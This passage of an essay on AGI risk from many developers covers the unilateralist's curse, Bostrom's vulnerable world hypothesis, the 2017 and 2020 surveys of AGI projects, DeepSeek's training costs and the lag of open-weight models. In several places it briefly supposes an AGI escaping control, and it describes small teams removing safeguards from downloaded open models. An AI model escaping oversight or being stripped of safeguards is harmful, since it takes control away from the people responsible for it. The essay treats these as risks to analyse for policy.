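An agent can correct its estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, so it should ask what the step is probably worth given that everyone else has judged it harmful. If steps are as likely to be good as bad, and their values vary as much as the agents' errors, each of four agents should act only when its estimate is above 1. This cuts the chance that at least one of them takes a step worth −1 from 50% to 9%. It also raises the chance that all four pass up a step worth +1 from almost zero to 6%.

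*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online essay, takes this reasoning further. A scientist who would be the only one to publish a risky paper should infer that the others have seen a problem, and stay silent. But if they are all silent for this reason, nobody can infer anything about the paper from their silence. Each scientist with a favourable impression should therefore publish only some of the time. For 15 scientists whose impressions are each right 75% of the time, the probability should be about 15%. The chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper then falls from 99% to 43%, and it stays near 42% however many scientists there are. A majority vote would cut it to under 2%.

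The essay cites evidence that firms bidding in US federal auctions avoid the winner's curse. Competing AGI projects would find it harder to avoid the unilateralist's curse. To correct for it, a project needs a rough idea of how many others could act, but the 2013 working paper notes that the parties may not even know of one another's existence. Sharing evidence could give a rival valuable methods, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous.

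The principle also applies only to people acting for the common good. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* noted that the argument changes if agents have different values or hidden incentives. A developer who wants profit or fame may estimate the danger correctly and go ahead anyway.

Even a well-meaning developer may think restraint is pointless. In the example with twenty agents, if one holds back, there is still a 96% chance that at least one of the other nineteen takes the step. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly concludes that making the catastrophe worse does not deter either side in a race from deploying first, because each would suffer it whoever caused it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. But when war broke out,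 he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

If only the developers vote, every voter is someone who was optimistic enough to start. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a participant who wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the others might reasonably exclude it, though that would not stop it from acting. An agreement that needs everyone's consent has the reverse problem, because one mistaken refusal can block it. If a pause is worth +1 and five developers judge it independently, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refuses.

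Scientists have sometimes held back together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced safety guidelines. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies have asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Their statement does not ask for a pause. National laws would only shift the problem from projects to countries, since the most optimistic country could still go ahead. Chatham House considers international cooperation on AI "near impossible" at present and expects that a durable system may emerge only after a crisis.

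### Is the curse usually harmful?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who defied the consensus, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, have done far more good than harm, and that society already discourages them enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history overall. They reply that the curse may have offset excessive deference in the past, and that scientists are less deferential now. The essay also accepts that caution makes sense for weapons technology. It makes sense for an AGI that might escape control too, because nobody could learn from the mistake and try again.

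Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a chemist who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three descriptions. He adds that small companies need to worry less than giants like Google, because regulators are more likely to be able to stop a small company's product after release. That is sensible for most products, but not for published weights or an escaped AI, which regulators can't withdraw whatever the size of the company.

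### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), the number of people able to take a dangerous step depends on how cheap and easy the technology is. Bostrom also uses an urn, but each ball is a new technology rather than a single AI. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will eventually become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this as a condition in which states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

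Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. It need not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons in which they are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, governments could not have controlled the ingredients. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would use such a weapon and could not be deterred.

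A technology that can do more damage in a single use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

An AGI that escapes control could be worse in one respect, because a well-meaning builder who underestimates the danger is enough to cause the disaster. Such people are surely far more common than people who want to end civilisation. Bostrom has a separate category for accidental devastation, but he reserves it for cases in which the main actors would have gone ahead even if they had been well coordinated, which resembles the case in which all developers make the same error. When most developers see the danger and one does not, coordination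 could still prevent the disaster.

For the cheap-technology version of the hypothesis to apply to AGI, four things would have to be true:

1. Small groups can build a dangerous AGI with knowledge and hardware that they can easily obtain.
2. One such AGI, or as many as people would actually build, can devastate civilisation despite the defences that exist by then.
3. Making an AGI safe is much harder than making one, or many builders don't try.
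4. Governments cannot find and stop the builders in time.

Bergal lists developments that would make the first and third conditions more likely. Safe AGI could be considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. Software could limit progress more than computing power does, or the computing power available to individuals could grow quickly. Large organisations could also fail to keep their software secret. The leading developers' enormous spending on computing suggests that small groups cannot yet meet the first condition. A method as cheap as the one Byrnes expects would change that, and so would a steep enough fall in the cost of copying the leaders. The fourth condition is less certain for AGI than for the imaginary bombs, because governments can track large clusters of AI chips more easily than glass and batteries.

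Bostrom notes that a black-ball technology might need special equipment and expertise for its first few years, so closer screening of the few people able to use it could gain time. If AGI follows that pattern, small projects would add little danger at first. Later, the danger would depend on how many people could start a project, and today's number of projects is a poor guide to that. Closing half of the projects would not help much if thousands of other groups could build a dangerous AGI and one was enough to cause a catastrophe.

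## Two surveys of AGI projects, 2017 and 2020

Estimating how much danger small projects add requires knowing how many there are and what they do. Seth Baum, co-author of the fault-tree model, made the first serious count for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research group Baum directs. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects. In the institute's *November Newsletter*, posted by de Neufville, Baum explained that research on AGI risk had until then been largely disconnected from what AGI developers were doing. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

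An increase from 45 to 72 looks like 60% growth in three years, but nearly all of it came from better searching.

### How the surveys counted

According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the 2017 survey, Baum searched eleven technical surveys of the field, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings, two online lists of projects, the web and Google Scholar. These sources are good for finding people who write papers. For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues added Crunchbase, a database of startups, and GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey.

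A project qualified if it was working towards AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence and had shown some public sign of activity in the previous three years. A blog post was enough, even if it reported no progress. The list of active projects for 2020 therefore includes Uber AI Labs, which Uber shut down that year, and Brain2Bot, a Nevada company whose founder stopped running it in 2019.

Fitzgerald and colleagues' most important rule was to leave out groups that did only deep learning (training many-layered neural networks, the method behind today's language models) unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many deep learning groups to examine one by one, and researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI.

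For each project that qualified, the researchers recorded seven attributes.

| Attribute | What the researchers recorded | The 72 projects of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Company, university, government, nonprofit or none | 39 at least partly in private companies, 15 at least partly academic |
| Open-source code | Whether anyone can download the project's AGI code | 33 yes, 5 on request, 34 no |
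| Military connections | Any military funding or collaboration, however slight | 9 yes, 2 no, 61 unknown |
| Nationality | Where the leadership is based, and any partner countries | 32 led from the US, 5 from China |
| Stated goals | What the project says its AGI is for | 38 benefiting humanity, 26 advancing knowledge, 3 profit (some state several) |
| Engagement on safety | Public work or statements on AGI safety | 18 active, 12 moderate, 4 dismissive, 38 unspecified |
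| Size | Mainly full-time staff, but also funding, publications and results | 30 small, 23 small-medium, 13 medium, 2 medium-large, 4 large |

These findings come from public information, much of it written by the projects themselves. For-profit companies ran 45 of the projects, but only three projects gave profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched only in English and acknowledge that other researchers might classify the same projects differently. They call their count of 72 projects a lower bound and point out that a military project with serious strategic aims would probably be secret.

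### Why 45 became 72

By 2020, 12 of Baum's 45 projects were inactive and 33 were still active. Fitzgerald and colleagues added 39 projects, but 24 of those had existed in 2017 and Baum had missed them. They also found another project he had missed, BasicAI, which was active in 2017 but had since stopped. The corrected total for 2017 is therefore 70 projects, of which 57 were still active in 2020. Another 15 had started since 2017, so the actual increase was from 70 to 72.

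Of the 39 additions, 26 came from the new search methods: 14 from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. With the old methods alone, the researchers would have found 46 projects in 2020, one more than Baum found in 2017.

The figure of 70 may still be too low, because inactive projects are hard to find in retrospect. By 2020, 27% of the 45 projects that Baum found at the time were inactive, compared with only one of the 25 found later. If the overlooked projects had become inactive at the same rate as Baum's, there would have been about 33 of them, bringing the 2017 total to 78. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought they had probably not missed many, since profiles on Crunchbase and GitHub usually stay online after a project ends. But they also found six projects that were active in 2017 and had no public presence until later, and suggested that about six more might be in the same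 position in 2020. Adding those six to the 2020 count also gives 78. These corrections are rough, but none of them gives growth close to 60%.

The extra searching added 39 projects, of which 25 were small, 12 were small-medium and two were medium. Baum had apparently found every larger project the first time. The total therefore depends heavily on how hard someone looks for small projects, while the number of large ones hardly changes. This makes the total hard to use as a measure of risk.

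Fitzgerald and colleagues listed another 39 efforts that described themselves as working on AGI or something related but showed little or no sign of doing so. Including them would have brought the total to 111 projects. The GitHub entries included a program that plays checkers, several chatbots and a software library for handling dates and times. Three companies advertised AGI on Crunchbase, one for developing medical treatments and another for investing, but none had a working website. The researchers suspected that some of these efforts used the term to attract attention, though they couldn't rule out that others were doing real AGI work in private.

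### What the small projects were

The next table combines the size and safety ratings from the survey's project entries. The staff numbers are approximate, because a project with few employees but many collaborators or publications could get a higher size rating.

| Size | Full-time staff | Projects | Active on safety | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | About 5 or fewer | 30 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 19 |
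| Small-medium | About 5 to 15 | 23 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Medium | About 15 to 30 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Medium-large | About 30 to 50 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large | About 50 or more | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If those staff numbers held for every project, the 30 small ones would have employed no more than about 150 people in total. Some were one person's hobby. The largest projects had more than a hundred times as many staff as the smallest.

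Drayker, in Brazil, was trying to build an AGI called DK. It described itself as a "federation" and an "embassy", but its leader, Hyadhuad Lucer, seemed to be the only public member of the team. The project planned to complete its first main projects between 2027 and 2030.

Srikanth Srinivas founded Astrum in Canada in 2019 to make AGI "a reality within the next decade". By the time of the 2020 survey, Srinivas had taken a job at another AI company, Scale AI, so Astrum may have had no full-time staff.

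Răzvan Flavius Panda created Fairy Tale Artificial General Intelligence Solutions to help people collaborate remotely on creating safe AGI. Panda set up a company in Dublin in 2017 and kept the project going online after the company was dissolved in March 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues rated the project active on safety.

WILLIAM, in Ukraine, had a more recognisable research programme. Arthur Franz and Michael Löffler were trying to build a general learner based on efficient data compression, on the theory that a program that finds the shortest description of its data has discovered the patterns in it. They won a prize at the 2019 AGI conference, but the project was still among the 30 smallest.

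None of these projects had the people and computing power that the credibility argument requires, and only WILLIAM had published much that an outsider could judge. A few small projects were harder to dismiss. AIXI, for example, was a mathematical theory of general intelligence by Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University. Hutter proved that it would find the most intelligent AI with infinite computing power. AIXI is therefore important as theory but cannot be built as specified, although researchers have programmed approximate versions.

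The safety ratings somewhat support the idea that small projects are more careless. Only four of the 30 small projects were active on safety, compared with three of the six largest. But the standard for "active" was generous, requiring only some dedicated effort. Cognitive Science & Solutions earned the rating by describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Susaro earned it by promising unprecedented safety, even though its leader had dismissed a class of AGI doomsday scenarios as logically incoherent. Ilya Shishkin, the developer of Binary Neurons Network in Russia, was rated moderate for his view that an AI would see through any attempt to instil values in it, and that people's only hope was for it to take pity on them.

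More than half of the projects had no rating because the researchers found no public position. A one-person project may never have written about safety, so a missing rating is weak evidence of recklessness. A good rating is not strong evidence of safety either. Fitzgerald and colleagues rated both OpenAI and DeepMind as active. Five years later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) found no explicit strategy from Google DeepMind for keeping an AGI aligned or under control, and no public quantitative safety plan from OpenAI.

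### What became of them

The four large projects in 2020 were OpenAI, DeepMind, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. OpenAI and DeepMind went on to lead the field, but the other two did not produce a leading AI model. Blue Brain, in Lausanne, was building a detailed simulation of a mouse brain. The Human Brain Project was a European research consortium with about $1 billion in funding over the ten years from 2013.

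The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project were largely neuroscience, and neither was mainly trying to build an AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues included brain simulations because a working copy of a human brain would have general intelligence. The two projects shared a founder, Henry Markram, and a research strategy, so their results amount to one failed approach more than two. Even with a billion dollars and a large staff, that approach was far from producing an AGI.

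Size was still a good guide to which of the 72 projects would matter. The four largest included both OpenAI and DeepMind, while four picked at random would have had only about a 1 in 426 chance of including both. This test is easy to overrate, since it rests on two successes and both companies were already famous in 2020.

The smaller projects that ended before 2020 mostly did so when their people left. Of the 12 projects in Baum's survey that had become inactive, several depended on one academic. SNePS, a project at the State University of New York at Buffalo whose publications went back to 1969, ended when its leaders retired. Icarus and DeSTIN stopped after their leaders moved to other jobs. Microsoft bought Maluuba, a Montréal company that aimed to solve AGI, and absorbed it into its own research division.

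Some people from these projects moved to leading developers. By 2020 Hutter was on leave at DeepMind, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a co-founder of the company that became Uber AI Labs, had joined Google Brain. A small project can therefore contribute to someone else's AGI by training or attracting people whom a larger developer later hires, as well as by publishing its results.

Nobody seems to have followed all 72 projects since 2020, but some had set deadlines. In a 2011 interview, Pei Wang of Temple University suggested that the reasoning system NARS might reach human-level AI by 2021. ORBAI, a small American company, intended to have an AGI by 2025. Neither project met its date. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese nonprofit, was aiming for about 2030.

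A few of the older projects are still going. *AGI Projects Survey* (2025), an informal online list, describes a new version of Goertzel's OpenCog as in active development, with pilot modules being tested. It also lists SingularityNET, Goertzel's online marketplace for AI programs. But survival is weak evidence of progress. Two other projects in the 2020 survey, Soar and Cyc, date from 1981 and 1984.

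### How much the failures prove

No project with 15 or fewer staff in 2020 has since built an AGI, but this is only weak support for the credibility argument, because almost anyone would have expected it. Suppose each of the 53 small and small-medium projects had an independent 1% chance of building one in the six years after the survey. The probability that all of them would fail would still be 59%. With a one in 100,000 chance for each project, that probability would be 99.95%.

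So the failures are only about 1.7 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. The observer in the earlier example, who gave the higher figure a 10% chance, should lower that chance only to about 6% after all 53 projects fail. OpenAI and DeepMind have not produced an uncontrolled takeoff either, and nobody concludes that they were never credible.

Partial results are better evidence, because a project that is getting closer to AGI should usually have something to show for it, such as a system that does well on tasks it wasn't designed for. OpenAI and DeepMind have produced a long series of such systems since 2020, while none of the 30 small projects has built a model near the frontier. On the usual view that AGI will come through visible improvements, this counts heavily against the small projects. It counts for less on Byrnes's view that a successful project would look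 irrelevant until shortly before it reached AGI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues cautiously suggested that a few large projects might be responsible for most of the progress, and that policymakers might do best to concentrate on those. But they recommended studying capability directly instead of relying on size. They also acknowledged that the first AGI might come from "a small, underfunded group that just happens to get lucky", though the survey doesn't show how likely that is.

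Some of the 72 projects also shared leaders, institutions or ideas, so they were not 72 independent chances of success. Markram had two brain projects, Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran two projects. One of Wang's research assistants had created ANSNA, a variation on NARS. If the idea behind NARS cannot produce an AGI, ANSNA will probably fail too.

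### What the count missed

Leaving out most deep-learning groups made the survey manageable, but it excluded most of the people using the method that later succeeded. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that if AGI could come from deep learning, the real landscape would look very different from the one they described. Their list includes many brain simulations and cognitive architectures, which are programs modelled on theories of how the mind is organised, so it is a better test of those approaches than of small teams in general.

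The researchers considered Google Brain, for example, but excluded it because it focused mainly on narrow AI. Several of the transformer's inventors had worked there. The researchers also looked carefully for AGI projects at seven large technology companies, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, and found none. Alibaba has since developed Qwen, a widely used family of language models.

Size ratings could also hide how quickly a project might grow. The researchers rated only the part of an organisation working on AGI, so Baidu Research and Tencent AI Lab both received a rating of small-medium, the same rating a startup with ten employees would get.

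Baum had already noticed in 2017 that some of the small Chinese projects belonged to large organisations that could expand them quickly. An independent company with ten employees has no parent organisation that could do the same.

The 2020 survey included a one-person "embassy" in Brazil, but not Anthropic or DeepSeek, two of the most important developers of the following years, because neither existed yet. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was founded in 2023. By January 2026, Chinese open-weight models such as its R1 were closing in on American frontier models released only months earlier, according to Epoch AI (2026).

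The survey does give a rough value for one number in Barrett and Baum's work, the rate at which new actors appear. Fifteen projects started between 2017 and 2020, not counting any that came and went unnoticed. At about five a year, a hundred would start in twenty years. With the values of *a* and *b* used earlier for small projects, those hundred would create a risk of between 0.05% and 39%. Knowing the rate hardly narrows the range, because the risk depends on what share of the new projects are like Anthropic rather than Astrum.

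Changes in vocabulary make a new count harder still. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) observed that some leading companies had become more explicit about AGI being their ultimate goal. A survey can therefore count a company as a new AGI project just because it describes the same work differently. A survey can also miss a company that avoids the term. Keep the Future Human, a website about AGI, notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei dislikes "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI", by which he means something many people would call AGI. A strict reading of the 2020 survey's rule on deep learning might have excluded Anthropic even if the company had existed then.

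No later count on the same scale appears to exist, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page still features the 2020 survey. The nearest substitute is PitchBook's *2024 Emerging Space Brief AGI Research* (2024), which tracks the number and value of venture capital deals in AGI research. The number of deals differs from the number of projects, because one company can account for several deals and a hobbyist who never raises money does not appear.

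## DeepSeek and the cost of catching up

Less than two years after its founding in 2023, DeepSeek published a model that matched one of OpenAI's best systems on several hard tests. The company is therefore the best-known evidence that a project with far fewer chips than the leaders can catch up. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, owns and finances it. DeepSeek's reputation rests on V3, a general language model released in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model released a month later. Reasoning models work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering.

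### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules by slowing the connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, assuming an H800 rents for $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that turning V3's base model into R1 cost another $294,000.

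| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Teaching V3 to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final adjustments to V3 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Turning V3's base model into R1 | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

This is what it would cost to rent the chips for the hours of the final runs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also omits salaries, any failed runs, and the trials for R1 that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so it also had to pay for chips that it would keep long after V3 was finished. Renting 2,048 H800s for a full year at the same price would cost about $36 million.

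At the other developers Denain and Wu examined, final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of computing budgets. If DeepSeek's share was similar, all the computing behind V3 and R1, including research, cost roughly $26 million to $61 million. That is a better estimate of the cost of catching up than $5.6 million, though it still excludes staff.

### How DeepSeek saved computing

V3 is a "mixture of experts". Much of the network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing step sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. A conventional model of that size would need about 18 times as much computing per token. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model could perform as well with fewer parameters. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of about twofold.

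The design is efficient only if the experts share the load, since chips sit idle when most tokens go to the same few. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven routing during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only where tokens go. After each training step, the system lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

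Other savings came from the way DeepSeek used its chips. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but take half the memory. It scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating, which partly made up for the H800's slow connections. It also compressed what the model stores about the text it has already read, which makes V3 cheaper to run.

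R1's training was simpler than its results might suggest. DeepSeek gave an early version, R1-Zero, problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming tasks. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts, and a program scored them. Each attempt then received a value of

(its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation,

and training made attempts with high values more likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and correctness is all that counts, each right one is worth about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Comparing attempts with one another removes the need for a second large network to predict how well the model should do. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek then added some examples and further training to make R1 readable and more useful for ordinary requests.

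| Test | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, but it scored lower on graduate-level science and much lower on code editing and factual knowledge. OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, attributes R1's success to how quickly DeepSeek switched to reasoning models, ahead of many American companies. DeepSeek was following OpenAI's lead, which supports Bergal's observation that smaller teams can reproduce results soon after larger ones obtain them.

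### In what sense DeepSeek was small

DeepSeek was small compared with OpenAI. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024, roughly eighty times the rental value of DeepSeek's two runs, although OpenAI's figure covers a full year of models. The gap in training compute was smaller. A standard approximation, six operations per active parameter per token, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model above 10²⁵.

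DeepSeek, though, was far larger than the small projects in the 2020 survey, none of which had anything like 2,048 advanced chips or a hedge fund to pay for them. It also passed the test of credibility before it became famous. V3's main architectural ideas had already worked in its predecessor, V2, so anyone following the company could have seen results along the way.

DeepSeek's success therefore counts against a narrow version of the credibility argument, in which only the two or three richest companies matter. It does little to raise *a* for a hobbyist. Developers with tens or hundreds of millions of dollars fall between the hobbyist and OpenAI, and DeepSeek showed that one of them could get close to the frontier within months.

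### The access effect and the performance effect

DeepSeek's savings are part of a general trend, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe with a simple model. Money buys computing at a rate that depends on the price of hardware, and computing buys performance at a rate that depends on the quality of the algorithms. Both rates improve over time, with two consequences:

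- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys more performance each year, so the largest developers can go further than before.

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had already drawn this distinction for methods that need less data.

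The access effect can be very fast. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price halved about every six months. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the price of matching it also falls tenfold every two years, a developer with $10 million can do it in 2025 and one with $1 million in 2027, but a hobbyist with $10,000 can't until 2031. DeepSeek was ahead of this schedule. By the end of 2024 it had spent $5.6 million on the final run of a model it judged comparable to GPT-4o, GPT-4's more capable successor. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same costs.

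The performance effect explains why cheaper training does not put a small developer in the lead. Suppose a new method cuts costs tenfold and everyone adopts it. A developer with $1 million can now do what used to take $10 million, but one with $1 billion can do what used to take $10 billion, so the larger developer still has a thousand times the resources. DeepSeek published its methods, so larger developers could use them on larger clusters. Leaders also keep some of their advances secret and increase their spending faster than others. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the largest investors to discover most new capabilities first, including the dangerous ones.

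Smaller developers can catch up if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra computing has barely improved them since. But a smaller developer may not need to catch up to cause a catastrophe. If AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, a follower that passes this level is dangerous even if the leader is far ahead. The leader's advantage matters only if the leader can use it to limit the damage.

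### Whether better algorithms favour large developers

The dates in the GPT-4 example are based on the assumption that a better algorithm helps small and large developers equally. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made a similar assumption in *Algorithmic progress in language models* when they estimated that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient. They tested whether newer methods gained more from extra computing than older ones, and judged this effect negligible.

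Gundlach and colleagues tested it directly by training small models of different designs and sizes. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. To reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the scale of notable models in 2023, the trend implies a far larger advantage:

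| Source of efficiency gains, 2012–2023 | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and quantity of data | 3.7-fold |
| All other innovations in the estimate | 2.6-fold |
| Combined | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the combined gain, and both help more in larger training runs. At small scale, all the innovations together give less than a hundredfold improvement, even with generous estimates for those the group did not test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithms have improved at roughly the pace of hardware for developers with little computing power, while developers at the frontier have seen improvements of tens of thousands of times.

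This would make the hobbyist wait longer. A hundredfold gain over eleven years, combined with chips whose price performance doubles every two years, cuts costs tenfold about every three years. At that rate, the $10,000 version of GPT-4 would become possible in 2035 instead of 2031. The true small-scale gain may be less than a hundredfold, which would delay it further.

The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so small errors in the measured trend would change it considerably. Better tuning might also have narrowed the LSTM's disadvantage. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, the method behind R1. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. If that holds for R1, DeepSeek spent $294,000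 on an improvement that would otherwise have taken about $50 million of extra training, though reasoning models cost more to run.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation for it. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were expanding their computing at the time and were looking for methods that would use it. Researchers with few chips might look for different ones, as some of the new AI startups now do. The appendix also gives an extreme version of dependence on scale:

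capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T = 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 changes nothing, because the developer cannot use the better algorithms. With T = 1,000, the same improvement raises capability a hundredfold.

The training run for DeepSeek's V3 was about 250 times larger than the scale that Gundlach and colleagues used for 2023, so it was easily big enough to benefit from the transformer and its successors. Their result therefore implies a larger gap between hobbyists and DeepSeek than between DeepSeek and OpenAI.

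### Starting from somebody else's model

All of this applies to developers who train their own models from scratch. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1, so other developers can start from those instead. This saves a lot of computation, since nearly all of the computation used to make R1 went into training V3's base model.

| Route to a reasoning model | What the developer has to pay for | Approximate cost of computing |
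|---|---|---|
| Start from nothing | V3's final run and R1's training | $5.9 million, plus research |
| Start from V3's base model | R1's training only | $294,000 |
| Train a smaller open model on R1's answers | Fine-tuning of a model with 32 billion parameters | A few thousand dollars |

The middle route would take 512 H800s about twelve days. DeepSeek used the last route, called distillation, to improve open models from Alibaba and Meta. It fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions that R1's training had produced. *DeepSeek-R1* does not give a price for this, so the table estimates it from the number and length of the examples, assuming that the chips worked as efficiently as they did on V3. The distilled models reasoned better than the originals, though they are far smaller than R1.

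In the risk formula, a project's *a* therefore depends on the best model it can download as well as on its own resources. A two-person team cannot train a frontier model, but it can build on DeepSeek's model, remove the safeguards and connect it to the internet. If an open model ever comes close to dangerous capability, thousands of groups will be close to it too.

Projects that start from the same open model mostly succeed or fail together, like the hundred projects that shared one idea in the earlier example. One developer's decision to publish a model therefore matters more than the number of groups that download it.

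### The lag in late 2026

The gap between open and closed models shows how long a frontier capability takes to become available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each open-weight model, it identifies the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

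The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, but it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The gap at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3, so Raschka's figures show no steady narrowing.

Other measurements give longer lags, especially for skills that matter to safety.

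| Measurement | Lag of leading open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability, Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months |
| General capability, Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |
| Cybersecurity, UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

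Epoch AI used its own index, which combines many tests. The comparison of public and private questions comes from the online analysis *How far behind are open models?*. Its result suggests that public tests overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can prepare for them. The cybersecurity figures come from the institute's page *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The institute found that the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

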